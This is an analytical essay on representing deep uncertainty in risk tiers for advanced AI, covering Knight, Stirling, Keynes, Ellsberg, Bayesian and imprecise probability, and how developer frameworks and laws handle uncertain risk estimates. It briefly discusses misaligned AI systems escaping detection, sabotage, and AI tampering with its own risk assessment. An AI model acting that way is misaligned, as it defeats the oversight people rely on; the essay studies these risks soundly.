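# Representing Deep Uncertainty in Risk Tiers for Advanced AI

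## Risk tiers, capability thresholds and deep uncertainty

A risk tier is a category of AI system that a developer or regulator defines in advance by level of risk or capability. A system's tier determines which safeguards apply to it. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the tiers of the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk, requires an assessment of "high-risk" systems before they go on sale, applies lighter transparency rules to "limited" risk systems and places no requirements on "minimal" risk systems. Developers also have their own tiers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which they would deem severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

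The arrangement makes a company decide early what level of risk it will not accept and what it will do on reaching that level. Once this is in writing, the company has less room to justify exceeding that level when a launch is near. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, adds that tiers let the public see how much risk it is taking on.

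The public cannot tell from a system's risk tier how good the evidence behind it was. Suppose a regulator puts two systems in the same tier, with the same safeguards, because each developer estimates a 1% chance per year of a serious cyber incident. System A's developer based its estimate on hundreds of test runs, an outside team's repeat of those runs, and two years of incident reports on a nearly identical predecessor. System B's developer tested for a week and averaged three engineers' guesses, and those engineers would not be very surprised if the true figure were a hundred times lower or ten times higher.

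### Capability and harm

Most developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, set thresholds by capability, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system that triggers safeguards, used as a proxy for risk. For example, a developer might require stronger security for a model's weights once the model can break into a simulated company network without human help. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and a thief who copied them could run it.

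A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. Koessler and colleagues give a template for cyber risk, in which the likelihood that criminals use the system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Older industries have set specific numbers. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator calls the risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in ten thousand per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

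To compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one, risk managers often use expected harm. They multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where each h is the size of a harm and each p its probability. Caputo and colleagues define risk tiers in these terms, and illustrate them with a scheme that accepts an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but rejects a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one. Price the minor harm at $1 million and the serious one at $50 million, and the two acceptable cases come to $0.85 million and $0.5 million, the two unacceptable ones to $0.95 million and $2.5 million. A limit of $0.9 million separates them. But the result depends on the prices. If the serious harm costs $100 million, a 1% chance of it comes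 to $1 million, which is more than one of the rejected cases, and no single limit on expected harm will give all four verdicts.

The reason for setting tiers by capability rather than directly by risk is practical. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled but consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base a launch decision on. They advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Caputo and colleagues give numerical estimates a larger role. They would use estimates of likelihood and severity wherever these are feasible, scenarios where they are not, and capability alone as a last resort.

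Capability tests have weaknesses too. They establish only a lower bound on what a system can do, since a better tester might get more out of the same model. They also provide little information about the world around the system, such as who would misuse it and against whom. Whoever sets a threshold still has to judge how much harm a given capability leads to. For example, a developer can know precisely that a model passed 14 of 20 hacking tasks and have almost no idea whether 14 was the right threshold.

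### From Knight to deep uncertainty

Much of the later writing starts from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He described three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can work out the chance of rolling a six because a fair die has six equal faces. An insurer can find the chance of a fire by counting fires among similar buildings, although nobody would confidently say that a particular building has a "real" chance of burning on a particular day. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar decisions to count, and must rely on an estimate.

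Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances is known, and "uncertainty" for cases where it is not, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. He did not think the distinction was sharp, because no situation is entirely unprecedented, and any situation can be grouped with others if the standard of similarity is loose enough. AI governance uses "risk" more broadly, for any combination of likelihood and severity, measurable or not.

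Knight also noticed that people who act on an estimate judge how good it is, and that their actions depend as much on this judgement as on the estimate itself. Systems A and B have the same estimate and differ only in how far anyone should trust it. In some tension with this, Knight held that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a person who treats a decision as an isolated case. That description fits a developer deciding on a single launch better than a regulator who sorts many systems over many years.

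The current definition of deep uncertainty comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of policies whose effects run decades ahead. Lempert, Popper and Bankes took the word "deep" from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, but defined it themselves. Uncertainty is deep when experts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, which model describes the system, what probabilities to give its key quantities, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough. This definition is wider than Knight's because it covers models and values as well as probabilities, and disagreement as well as ignorance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, now uses almost the same wording (*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, 2024).

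Deep uncertainty differs from randomness and sampling error. A language model's output is partly random, so if it repeats the same simulated network attack, some attempts may succeed and others fail. A success rate of 30% describes this variation, much as "one in six" describes a die. Testers can only estimate that rate, but more runs reduce the sampling error. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, while 300 in 1,000 give one of about 27% to 33%. The uncertainty is deep when the question is how much damage criminals would do with the model in a year. Even a million more runs would not settle that, because it depends on which criminals get hold of the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

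### Four forms it takes in AI

Sometimes a harm is easy to foresee but no one can assign it a probability. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati give the example of a general-purpose model that can write code. It is easy to foresee that someone will bypass the model's safeguards and use it to write malware, but they argue that it is much less clear how anyone could assign a probability to this before the model is in wide use.

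In other cases, experts disagree about the causal model. For example, some developers test whether an AI system helps people synthesise a dangerous pathogen more than an internet search would. If it does, analysts who believe that would-be attackers mainly lack know-how will expect more attacks, while those who believe that attackers mainly lack materials and laboratory skill will expect hardly any change. These analysts can put the system in different tiers even if they all fully accept the test result.

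Some harms may be missing from any list. People can adapt a general-purpose system to tasks for which its makers never trained it, and new software around an old model can give it abilities it lacked on release. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies Kay and King's term "radical uncertainty" to frontier AI, meaning that people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. This goes beyond Knight's uncertainty, where one can at least list the events. It is especially a problem for a sum of expected harms, because a harm that nobody has thought of counts as zero. Lempert and colleagues discuss it as "surprise", alongside their three-part definition of deep uncertainty, but it also fits within that definition as an extreme case of not knowing the right model.

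People may also agree on what will happen but disagree about how bad it is. Caputo and colleagues doubt that damage to fundamental rights, or to the public's sources of information, can ever be quantified well. If one system will add $100 million a year to fraud losses and another will fill a country's news with convincing fabrications, better forecasts of either effect would not settle which system belongs in the higher tier. The dollar example above had the same problem, since doubling the value assigned to the serious harm was enough to change the ranking.

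Researchers disagree about how much of AI risk is like this. Fry argues that certain AI technologies pose deep uncertainties rather than "risks", because nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. Fry also argues that the choice of which harms to count already favours some people's interests over others'. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) is more optimistic and calls for thresholds based on measurable probabilities and connected to actual harms. Cyber risk is probably the best place to try this. Caputo and colleagues point out that the field has tested methods and a system for reporting incidents, and they expect AI to cause small cyber harms before large ones, which would give forecasters something to learn from. None of this carries over easily to loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals that its designers and users did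 not intend. Caputo and colleagues find even the severity of that harm hard to estimate, because the possible outcomes vary so much.

### Stirling's division

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, uses a different classification in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012). It is based on how firm people think their knowledge is, both of the probabilities and of the possible outcomes. Combining these two judgments gives four conditions.

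| | Outcomes seem well understood | Outcomes seem contested or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Stirling uses "risk" and "uncertainty" much as Knight does. "Ignorance" covers the surprises that nobody has listed. "Ambiguity" is unusual because it can persist after the outcome has occurred. In Stirling's example, much of the dispute over genetically modified crops is about what counts as harm (damage to health, to rural livelihoods, to control over seeds), so a complete record of the effects would not end it. The economist Daniel Ellsberg instead uses "ambiguity" to mean unknown probabilities, which Stirling would call uncertainty.

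Stirling's conditions do not correspond one-to-one with the four forms above. His "risk" is not deep uncertainty, and a disputed causal model has no category of its own. It belongs under uncertainty if the experts agree on the possible outcomes but disagree about their probabilities, and under ambiguity if they are considering different mechanisms of harm. Ambiguity includes disagreement about which question to ask, as well as about how bad an outcome is. The same evidence can lead to different answers to "Is this safe?" and "Is this worse than what we have now?" This matters for AI because many developers now assess marginal risk, the extra risk over some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines. Two companies can therefore agree on the facts and still reach different tiers.

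An earlier *Nature* article by Stirling shows how precise estimates can obscure all this. It compared 63 studies of what various energy technologies cost society through damage to health and the environment, a field with some of the most mature risk methods anywhere. Many of the studies gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, yet results across the 63 studies differed by orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the technologies. A policymaker who had read only one study would have had little reason to doubt its result.

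### What to do about system B

Anyone who assigns tiers on evidence like this has to decide how to show the uncertainty and how it should affect the tier. System B's label could carry a range instead of the 1%, a grade for the evidence beside the 1%, or a written account of what its developer does not know. Weak evidence might be a reason to move system B to a higher tier, since the true risk could be ten times the estimate, or a reason to leave it in place and order more tests. Koessler and colleagues treat the handling of uncertainty as partly a value judgement, like the weighing of harms against benefits, so better measurement alone will not settle it. A regulator could also make one decision without the other, for example by printing a frank warning beside the tier without changing the safeguards, or by raising the tier without explaining why.

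## What current AI safety frameworks say about uncertainty

Developers and lawmakers often specify how many deaths or how many dollars in damage make a harm severe, but rarely how probable that harm must be, or how good the evidence must be, before a system changes tier. A regulator would need both a probability threshold and a standard of evidence to treat systems A and B differently.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so a gap in the frameworks can easily reappear in the laws.

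### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That version paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2.

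Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four capability thresholds. A model reaches the lower weapons threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches the higher weapons threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons. The third threshold applies when a company relies heavily on AI systems and gives them wide access, and it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research and development.

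None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy is about cyberattacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but accepts that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify. A model that could break into company networks unaided would not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds for that ability, though it might well cross one of OpenAI's.

Only the research threshold includes numbers. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it can "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without much help from AI, and if it is "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling. Anthropic takes twice the rate to mean two normal years of progress in one year. If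 computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, then doubling the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

These numbers describe the speed of progress, but Anthropic specifies how sure it has to be only with the words "expect" and "plausible". A reader cannot tell whether "plausible" means a 5% or a 50% chance.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November stock-market filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the research threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, in the technical document published with its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that these findings can both be true. However, the word "met" does not show whether a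 finding is based on a measurement or a forecast. It is also unclear how a finding about future models affects the policy's duties that apply only once a particular model crosses the threshold.

### A strong argument in place of a probability

Crossing a threshold used to trigger a list of safeguards. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It recommends instead that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if its competitors do not.

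The policy also commits Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an "overall risk assessment", but does not require a probability or a range. It comes closest to setting a standard of evidence in its section on automated research. By the time AI systems can automate research, they may be doing much of the work behind the risk assessment and may be able to tamper with it, so Anthropic wants the analysis to meet "very high evidentiary standards". Anthropic does not define these standards, and it concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

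Outside reviewers could fill some of this gap. Under the policy, they judge whether a Risk Report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, which is close to grading the evidence. But their assessment appears in a separate document, and Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the report both covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the trust that oversees the company asks for one.

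In February Anthropic announced that the new reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, has headings that rate its claims in words such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "low". The part on misalignment, meaning an AI system acting in ways its developers would find clearly objectionable, does have a formula behind it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), sets it out. For each type of misalignment:

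risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

This is an ordinary calculation of expected harm, with words in place of numbers. For example, for misalignment that shows up across a wide range of situations but that Anthropic has not noticed, the post lists the probability as "very low" and the unprevented share as "somewhat low", and finds no rating for the harm. One reader might take these words to mean 1% and 30%, which multiply to 0.3%, while another might take them to mean 0.01% and 5%, which multiply to 0.0005%. Both readings are consistent with the words, but the first result is 600 times the second.

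The terms may not be independent either. Mowshowitz objects that if misalignment is widespread and still unknown, it has already escaped detection, so Anthropic is unlikely to have prevented the harm. On this view, the unprevented share should be high in the cases that matter. Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm, and its argument relies mostly on the low probability.

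### What moved the rating from "very low" to "low"

Between its February and August reports, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the wording Mowshowitz quotes from the report, Anthropic's claims taken together support "very low", but the company rates the risk "only low due to increased uncertainty".

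Anthropic thus raised the rating by one step because of its doubts about the argument. Mowshowitz disputes several of the claims but agrees with the increase, and would want it even if all of them held up. This is a reasonable way to be cautious, and a reader who sees only the final rating gets a warning that errs on the safe side. However, "low" could now mean either that the estimate went up or that it stayed the same and Anthropic trusts it less. More testing might fix a lack of confidence in the estimate but do nothing about a higher estimate.

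METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. It agreed with the risk rating but thought the evidence for it was poor. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

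METR had been harsher about an earlier rating. In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", and METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had not adequately supported this rating. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic itself was "less confident" that it was still below the research threshold.

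A rating can also fail because of something nobody thought to include. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case from the August report. Anthropic's filters, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not run on the contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic retroactively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low" after finding a gap it had not considered. A wider range around the February estimate would probably not have helped, because people usually draw such ranges around the risks they have already listed.

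### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, the same standard also applies during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

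The framework's second version, from April 2025, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Neither definition includes the probability that anyone will use the model for such attacks.

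A model is either in the Critical tier or not, but the evidence is seldom that clear. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that a forthcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Those hedges are useful because they roughly indicate the quality of the evidence, but OpenAI made them in a blog post, and the tier itself can't record them. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

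OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a second document that covers the company's legal duties, states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the law's computing-power thresholds. The same model can therefore count as a catastrophic risk under one document and not the other, even if no one disagrees about the evidence.

OpenAI's latest statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), adds controls at each stage of a model's life: containment during research, monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse after release, with a review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI wants safety cases to support such decisions, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls them "an aspirational north star".

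Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to a risk threshold. In its third version, from September 2025, a model reaches the critical level for cybersecurity if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Strictly applying this definition requires estimating how likely the attacks are, but it gives no figure for the expected harm or method for calculating it. In practice, the company tests capabilities, as the others do.

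### The EU Code, SB 53 and RAISE

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It is the only one of these documents that calls for a probability. A company that signs it agrees to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, a category that includes cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

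The Code allows signatories to express the estimate as a probability distribution, a risk matrix or a single word such as "moderate". System A's developer could therefore submit a full distribution and system B's developer just the word "moderate". Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must base these tiers on capabilities and may add risk estimates. They must also leave a safety margin that takes account of uncertainty, which makes some allowance for weak evidence.

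California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This definition gives numbers for severity but describes likelihood only with the words "foreseeable" and "material."

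This definition would cover ordinary cybercrime poorly. If criminals used a model in 10,000 attacks that cost $200,000 each, they would do $2 billion of damage, but no single incident would come near the limit. The law also counts a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so it would exclude an attack that a human criminal directs step by step. Any estimate of total yearly harm therefore measures something different from what the law covers.

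New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that made it similar to the California law. It takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires a developer to publish a probability of catastrophe or a grade for its evidence.

| Document | How it defines a tier or threshold | What it requires on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Significantly help"; "functionally substitute"; "plausible"; twice the normal rate of progress | No probability or range; a "strong argument", and outside review of the evidence in some cases |
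| OpenAI, version 2 | High and Critical capabilities, such as automating whole cyberattacks | No probability or range; risks "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale | No stated probability or range |
| EU Code | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, with risk estimates optional | An estimate of probability and severity, in numbers or words; a safety margin |
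| SB 53 | Thresholds that the developer chooses, for harm above 50 casualties or $1 billion in one incident | No probability, range or grade for the evidence |
| RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 after amendment | No probability, range or grade for the evidence |

### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

The main argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test a model before release but not the criminals who might use it. Koessler and colleagues made much the same point about unreliable risk estimates. In a 2024 revision of its framework, Anthropic stopped fixing its evaluations in advance, because preset tests can miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and because its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped its fixed safety buffer because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to support one.

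These are good reasons not to base a launch decision on a made-up probability, but capability thresholds also require judgement. Anthropic chose to begin with AI research partly because it is easier to assess than other fields, yet it still had to revise that threshold twice within five months. In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold referred to a doubling in AI progress, because some readers had thought it meant a doubling in researchers' productivity. In July it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

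Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way around it. Mowshowitz thinks companies should sometimes loosen their rules when they have good evidence, but that the bar should be much higher than it is now, especially when a decision is pending. Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications, and they may well have been, but an outsider would find it hard to tell a clarification from a convenient adjustment.

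### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria are grouped into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost none had set a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a number for the risk they were prepared to accept.

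The scores are a fair measure of what companies had written down by late 2025. They measure conduct less well, since a company can be more or less careful than its documents suggest. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite. The standard may be a little unfair to an honest developer. Aviation regulators can set precise limits because they have data from a vast number of flight-hours. An AI company that published a precise tolerance without evidence to support it could score higher on that criterion than one that declined to invent a number.

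A company's risk tolerance is separate from its estimate of the risk. It can decide to accept no more than a 1% yearly chance of a serious cyber incident even if it doesn't yet know how to estimate that chance. Weak evidence is therefore a much stronger reason to be cautious about the estimate than to leave the tolerance unstated.

### The Oxford order of methods

In June 2025, Caputo and colleagues proposed a way to use more numerical estimates in risk tiers without requiring them everywhere. Where assessors lack numerical estimates, they fall back on scenarios, and then on capability alone. In a scenario exercise, assessors might describe how a small criminal group could use a model to shut down a region's hospitals, then ask experts whether the model makes each step achievable.

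The order makes sense because it uses the best information available for each risk. Fraud losses have a statistical record and loss of control does not, and it would be silly to discard that record just to treat both risks the same way. But all three methods feed into one set of tiers, and someone reading the final tier may not know which method produced it. Suppose three systems land in the tier just below the top, one because its developer estimated $400 million of harm a year, another because a panel found a scenario believable, and the last because it passed 14 of 20 hacking tasks. A regulator could easily treat them as equally risky, which nobody has established. A system could also change tier when its developer switches methods, even if the risk stays the same.

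Printing the method beside the tier would take almost no effort and solve part of this problem, but it would not distinguish system A from system B. Both developers estimated likelihood, so both systems would get the "quantitative" label, even though system B's estimate is the average of three engineers' guesses. A careful scenario exercise might deserve more trust than that. The Oxford order ranks methods by the kind of answer they give, but the quality of an answer depends more on what went into it.

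*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds a lack of guidance on how to present risk estimates while preserving their uncertainty. For example, the engineers behind system B would not be very surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 0.01% to 10% a year. If their company wanted to publish that range instead of the 1%, it would have to decide for itself whether the range belongs in one tier or several.

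## What a probability can and cannot express

The company behind system B might reply that it doesn't need a range, because a probability already expresses uncertainty. If 1% is the engineers' best judgement, it is the honest figure to publish. Many statisticians would agree, but most of the opposing argument is hard to dispute.

### Why one number might not be enough

As systems A and B show, strong and weak evidence can support the same probability. A reasonable person may want to act differently in the two cases. If so, the probability leaves out something that matters to the decision.

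The economist John Maynard Keynes called the missing quantity "weight" in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). On his account, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its weight depends on the amount of relevant knowledge compared with relevant ignorance. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. If system B's developer ran another 500 tests and still arrived at 1%, that probability would have more weight. Low weight also differs from low probability. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points to a footnote where Keynes explains that by "very uncertain" he does not mean "very improbable".

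Keynes admitted that he did not know how much importance to attach to weight, and thought people could compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases. Systems A and B are easy to compare because A's developer has more evidence of every kind. It would be much harder to compare a system that has thousands of test runs and no incident reports with one that has the reverse.

The disputed step is that weight can reasonably affect a choice. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that for many reasonable people it does. He imagined two urns of 100 balls each, one with exactly 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with an unknown mix of the two colours. A person who draws the winning colour gets $100. Most people Ellsberg asked preferred the known urn when red was the winning colour, and also when black was. No probability of drawing red from the unknown urn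 can explain both choices, because the first suggests a probability below 50% and the second suggests one above 50%.

His better-known example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, even though it gives no reason to prefer either bet. This reversal violates an axiom of Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, the standard theory at the time. Under that axiom, whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them.

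Ellsberg informally polled some leading decision theorists on these choices at seminars and gave them time to reconsider. Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, but Savage himself broke them. The proportions mean little in such an informal poll, but the result is hard to dismiss as carelessness. A minority preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable, so the result does not show that weak evidence always calls for caution.

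### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, to be revised as evidence arrives. They would say that most of Ellsberg's subjects made a natural mistake. If a person flips a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, the unknown urn gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mix. Someone who is free to pick the colour therefore gains nothing by paying extra for the known urn. This argument helps a regulator less, because a regulator cannot choose to bet on harm instead of safety.

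Bayesians can also get a probability out of almost any state of belief. They can offer one of system B's engineers a choice between $100 if the system causes a serious incident this year and $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 10 of the 1,000 balls are red. If she prefers the urn, they remove red balls until she no longer cares which bet she gets. The share of balls that are red is then her probability of a serious incident. She may find the choice uncomfortable, but she can still answer when the evidence is thin. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if they had a single, definite set of probabilities.

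A decision-maker also seems to need a probability. Suppose that releasing a system would bring $2 million a year in benefits, and that a serious incident would cost $50 million. By expected value, release is worthwhile only if the yearly probability of an incident is below 4%. A company that releases the system acts as if the probability is below 4%, and one that holds it back acts as if it is above, even if neither states a number. This argument is strong, but it proves a little less than Bayesians sometimes want, because the decision depends only on which side of 4% the probability falls. A company that is sure the probability is below 3% can decide without a more exact figure.

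Bayesians also deny that their theory leaves out the weight of evidence. They can assign a probability to each possible rate of harm, and the spread of those probabilities shows how much evidence there is.

### Two systems at 5%

Suppose two systems each have a 5% chance of causing serious harm in a year of use. For the well-tested system, the developer represents its beliefs about the true rate with a Beta(50, 950) distribution, and for the little-tested system with Beta(0.5, 9.5). A Beta(a, b) distribution spreads probability over all the rates from 0 to 100%, and its average is

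estimate = a / (a + b)

which gives 50/1,000 and 0.5/10, or 5% in both cases. Each harmful year adds one to a, and each harmless year adds one to b. The sum a + b therefore works roughly like a count of the years already observed, 1,000 for one system and 10 for the other.

| | Well-tested system | Little-tested system |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 5% | 5% |
| Range with a 95% probability of containing the true rate | About 3.7% to 6.4% | About 0.005% to 24% |
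| Estimate after one harmful year | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| Estimate after one harmless year | 5.0% | 4.5% |

One harmful year barely changes the estimate for the well-tested system (51/1,001) but nearly triples it for the other (1.5/11). The distributions thus contain the information Keynes wanted, which the shared figure of 5% leaves out.

Even so, the two systems have the same expected harm today. If an incident costs $50 million, each system's expected harm for the year is 5% × $50 million, or $2.5 million. Expected harm is proportional to the incident rate, so it depends on the average rate and not on the spread. The possibility that the true rate is 20% is offset by the possibility that it is close to zero. A regulator making a single, final choice about one year of use, based on expected harm, has no reason to treat the systems differently.

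The difference matters if the regulator can change its decision after learning more. Suppose each system brings $3 million a year in benefits, so that it is worth running while the estimated chance of a harmful year is below 6%, and the regulator allows one year of use before deciding whether to continue. That year cannot change the decision about the well-tested system, because its estimate will stay below 6% whatever happens. The little-tested system has a 5% chance of a harmful year, which would raise its expected harm to $6.8 million a year and lead the regulator to withdraw it. Withdrawing it would avoid a net loss of $3.8 million in each later year. Since there is a 5% chance of needing the option to withdraw, that option is worth about $190,000 for each later year.

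This benefit disappears if nobody can withdraw the system. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so the release is close to a single, final choice. With a limited release through its own servers, the developer can still withdraw the model, so this kind of release is more valuable when the evidence is thin.

If the regulator instead approves both systems for ten years without review, the expected number of harmful years is 0.5 for each, but the chance of at least one is about 40% for the well-tested system and 31% for the little-tested one. The little-tested system is more likely to cause no harm, and also more likely to cause harm several times. If several incidents would do more than several times the damage of one, perhaps because public services could not recover in between, the little-tested system has the higher expected harm.

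The weak point here is the choice of 0.5 and 9.5. Beta(5, 95) and Beta(0.1, 1.9) also average 5%, but after one harmful year their means rise to 5.9% and 36.7%. Three engineers' guesses cannot settle which distribution is right, so the Bayesian has to invent a measure of weight in the case where weight matters most.

### Sets of probabilities

An imprecise probability avoids choosing one distribution. The analyst keeps a set M of all the distributions that the evidence does not rule out, and reports the lowest and highest probabilities that they give to an event A:

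lower probability of A = the smallest P(A) for any P in M

upper probability of A = the largest P(A) for any P in M

Strictly, the lower and upper probabilities are the greatest lower bound and least upper bound over the set of distributions M, since there may be no member of the set that reaches them. The same method gives lower and upper values for expected harm. If M has only one member, the two bounds are equal and the result is an ordinary probability. When new evidence arrives, the analyst updates every distribution in the set.

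Ellsberg's urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, while the probability of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of drawing "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3, while that of "red or yellow" could be anything from 1/3 to 1. Most people bet on red over black and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", choosing the exact probability both times. For system B, a probability between 0.01% and 10% of causing $50 million in harm gives an expected harm between $5,000 and $5 million.

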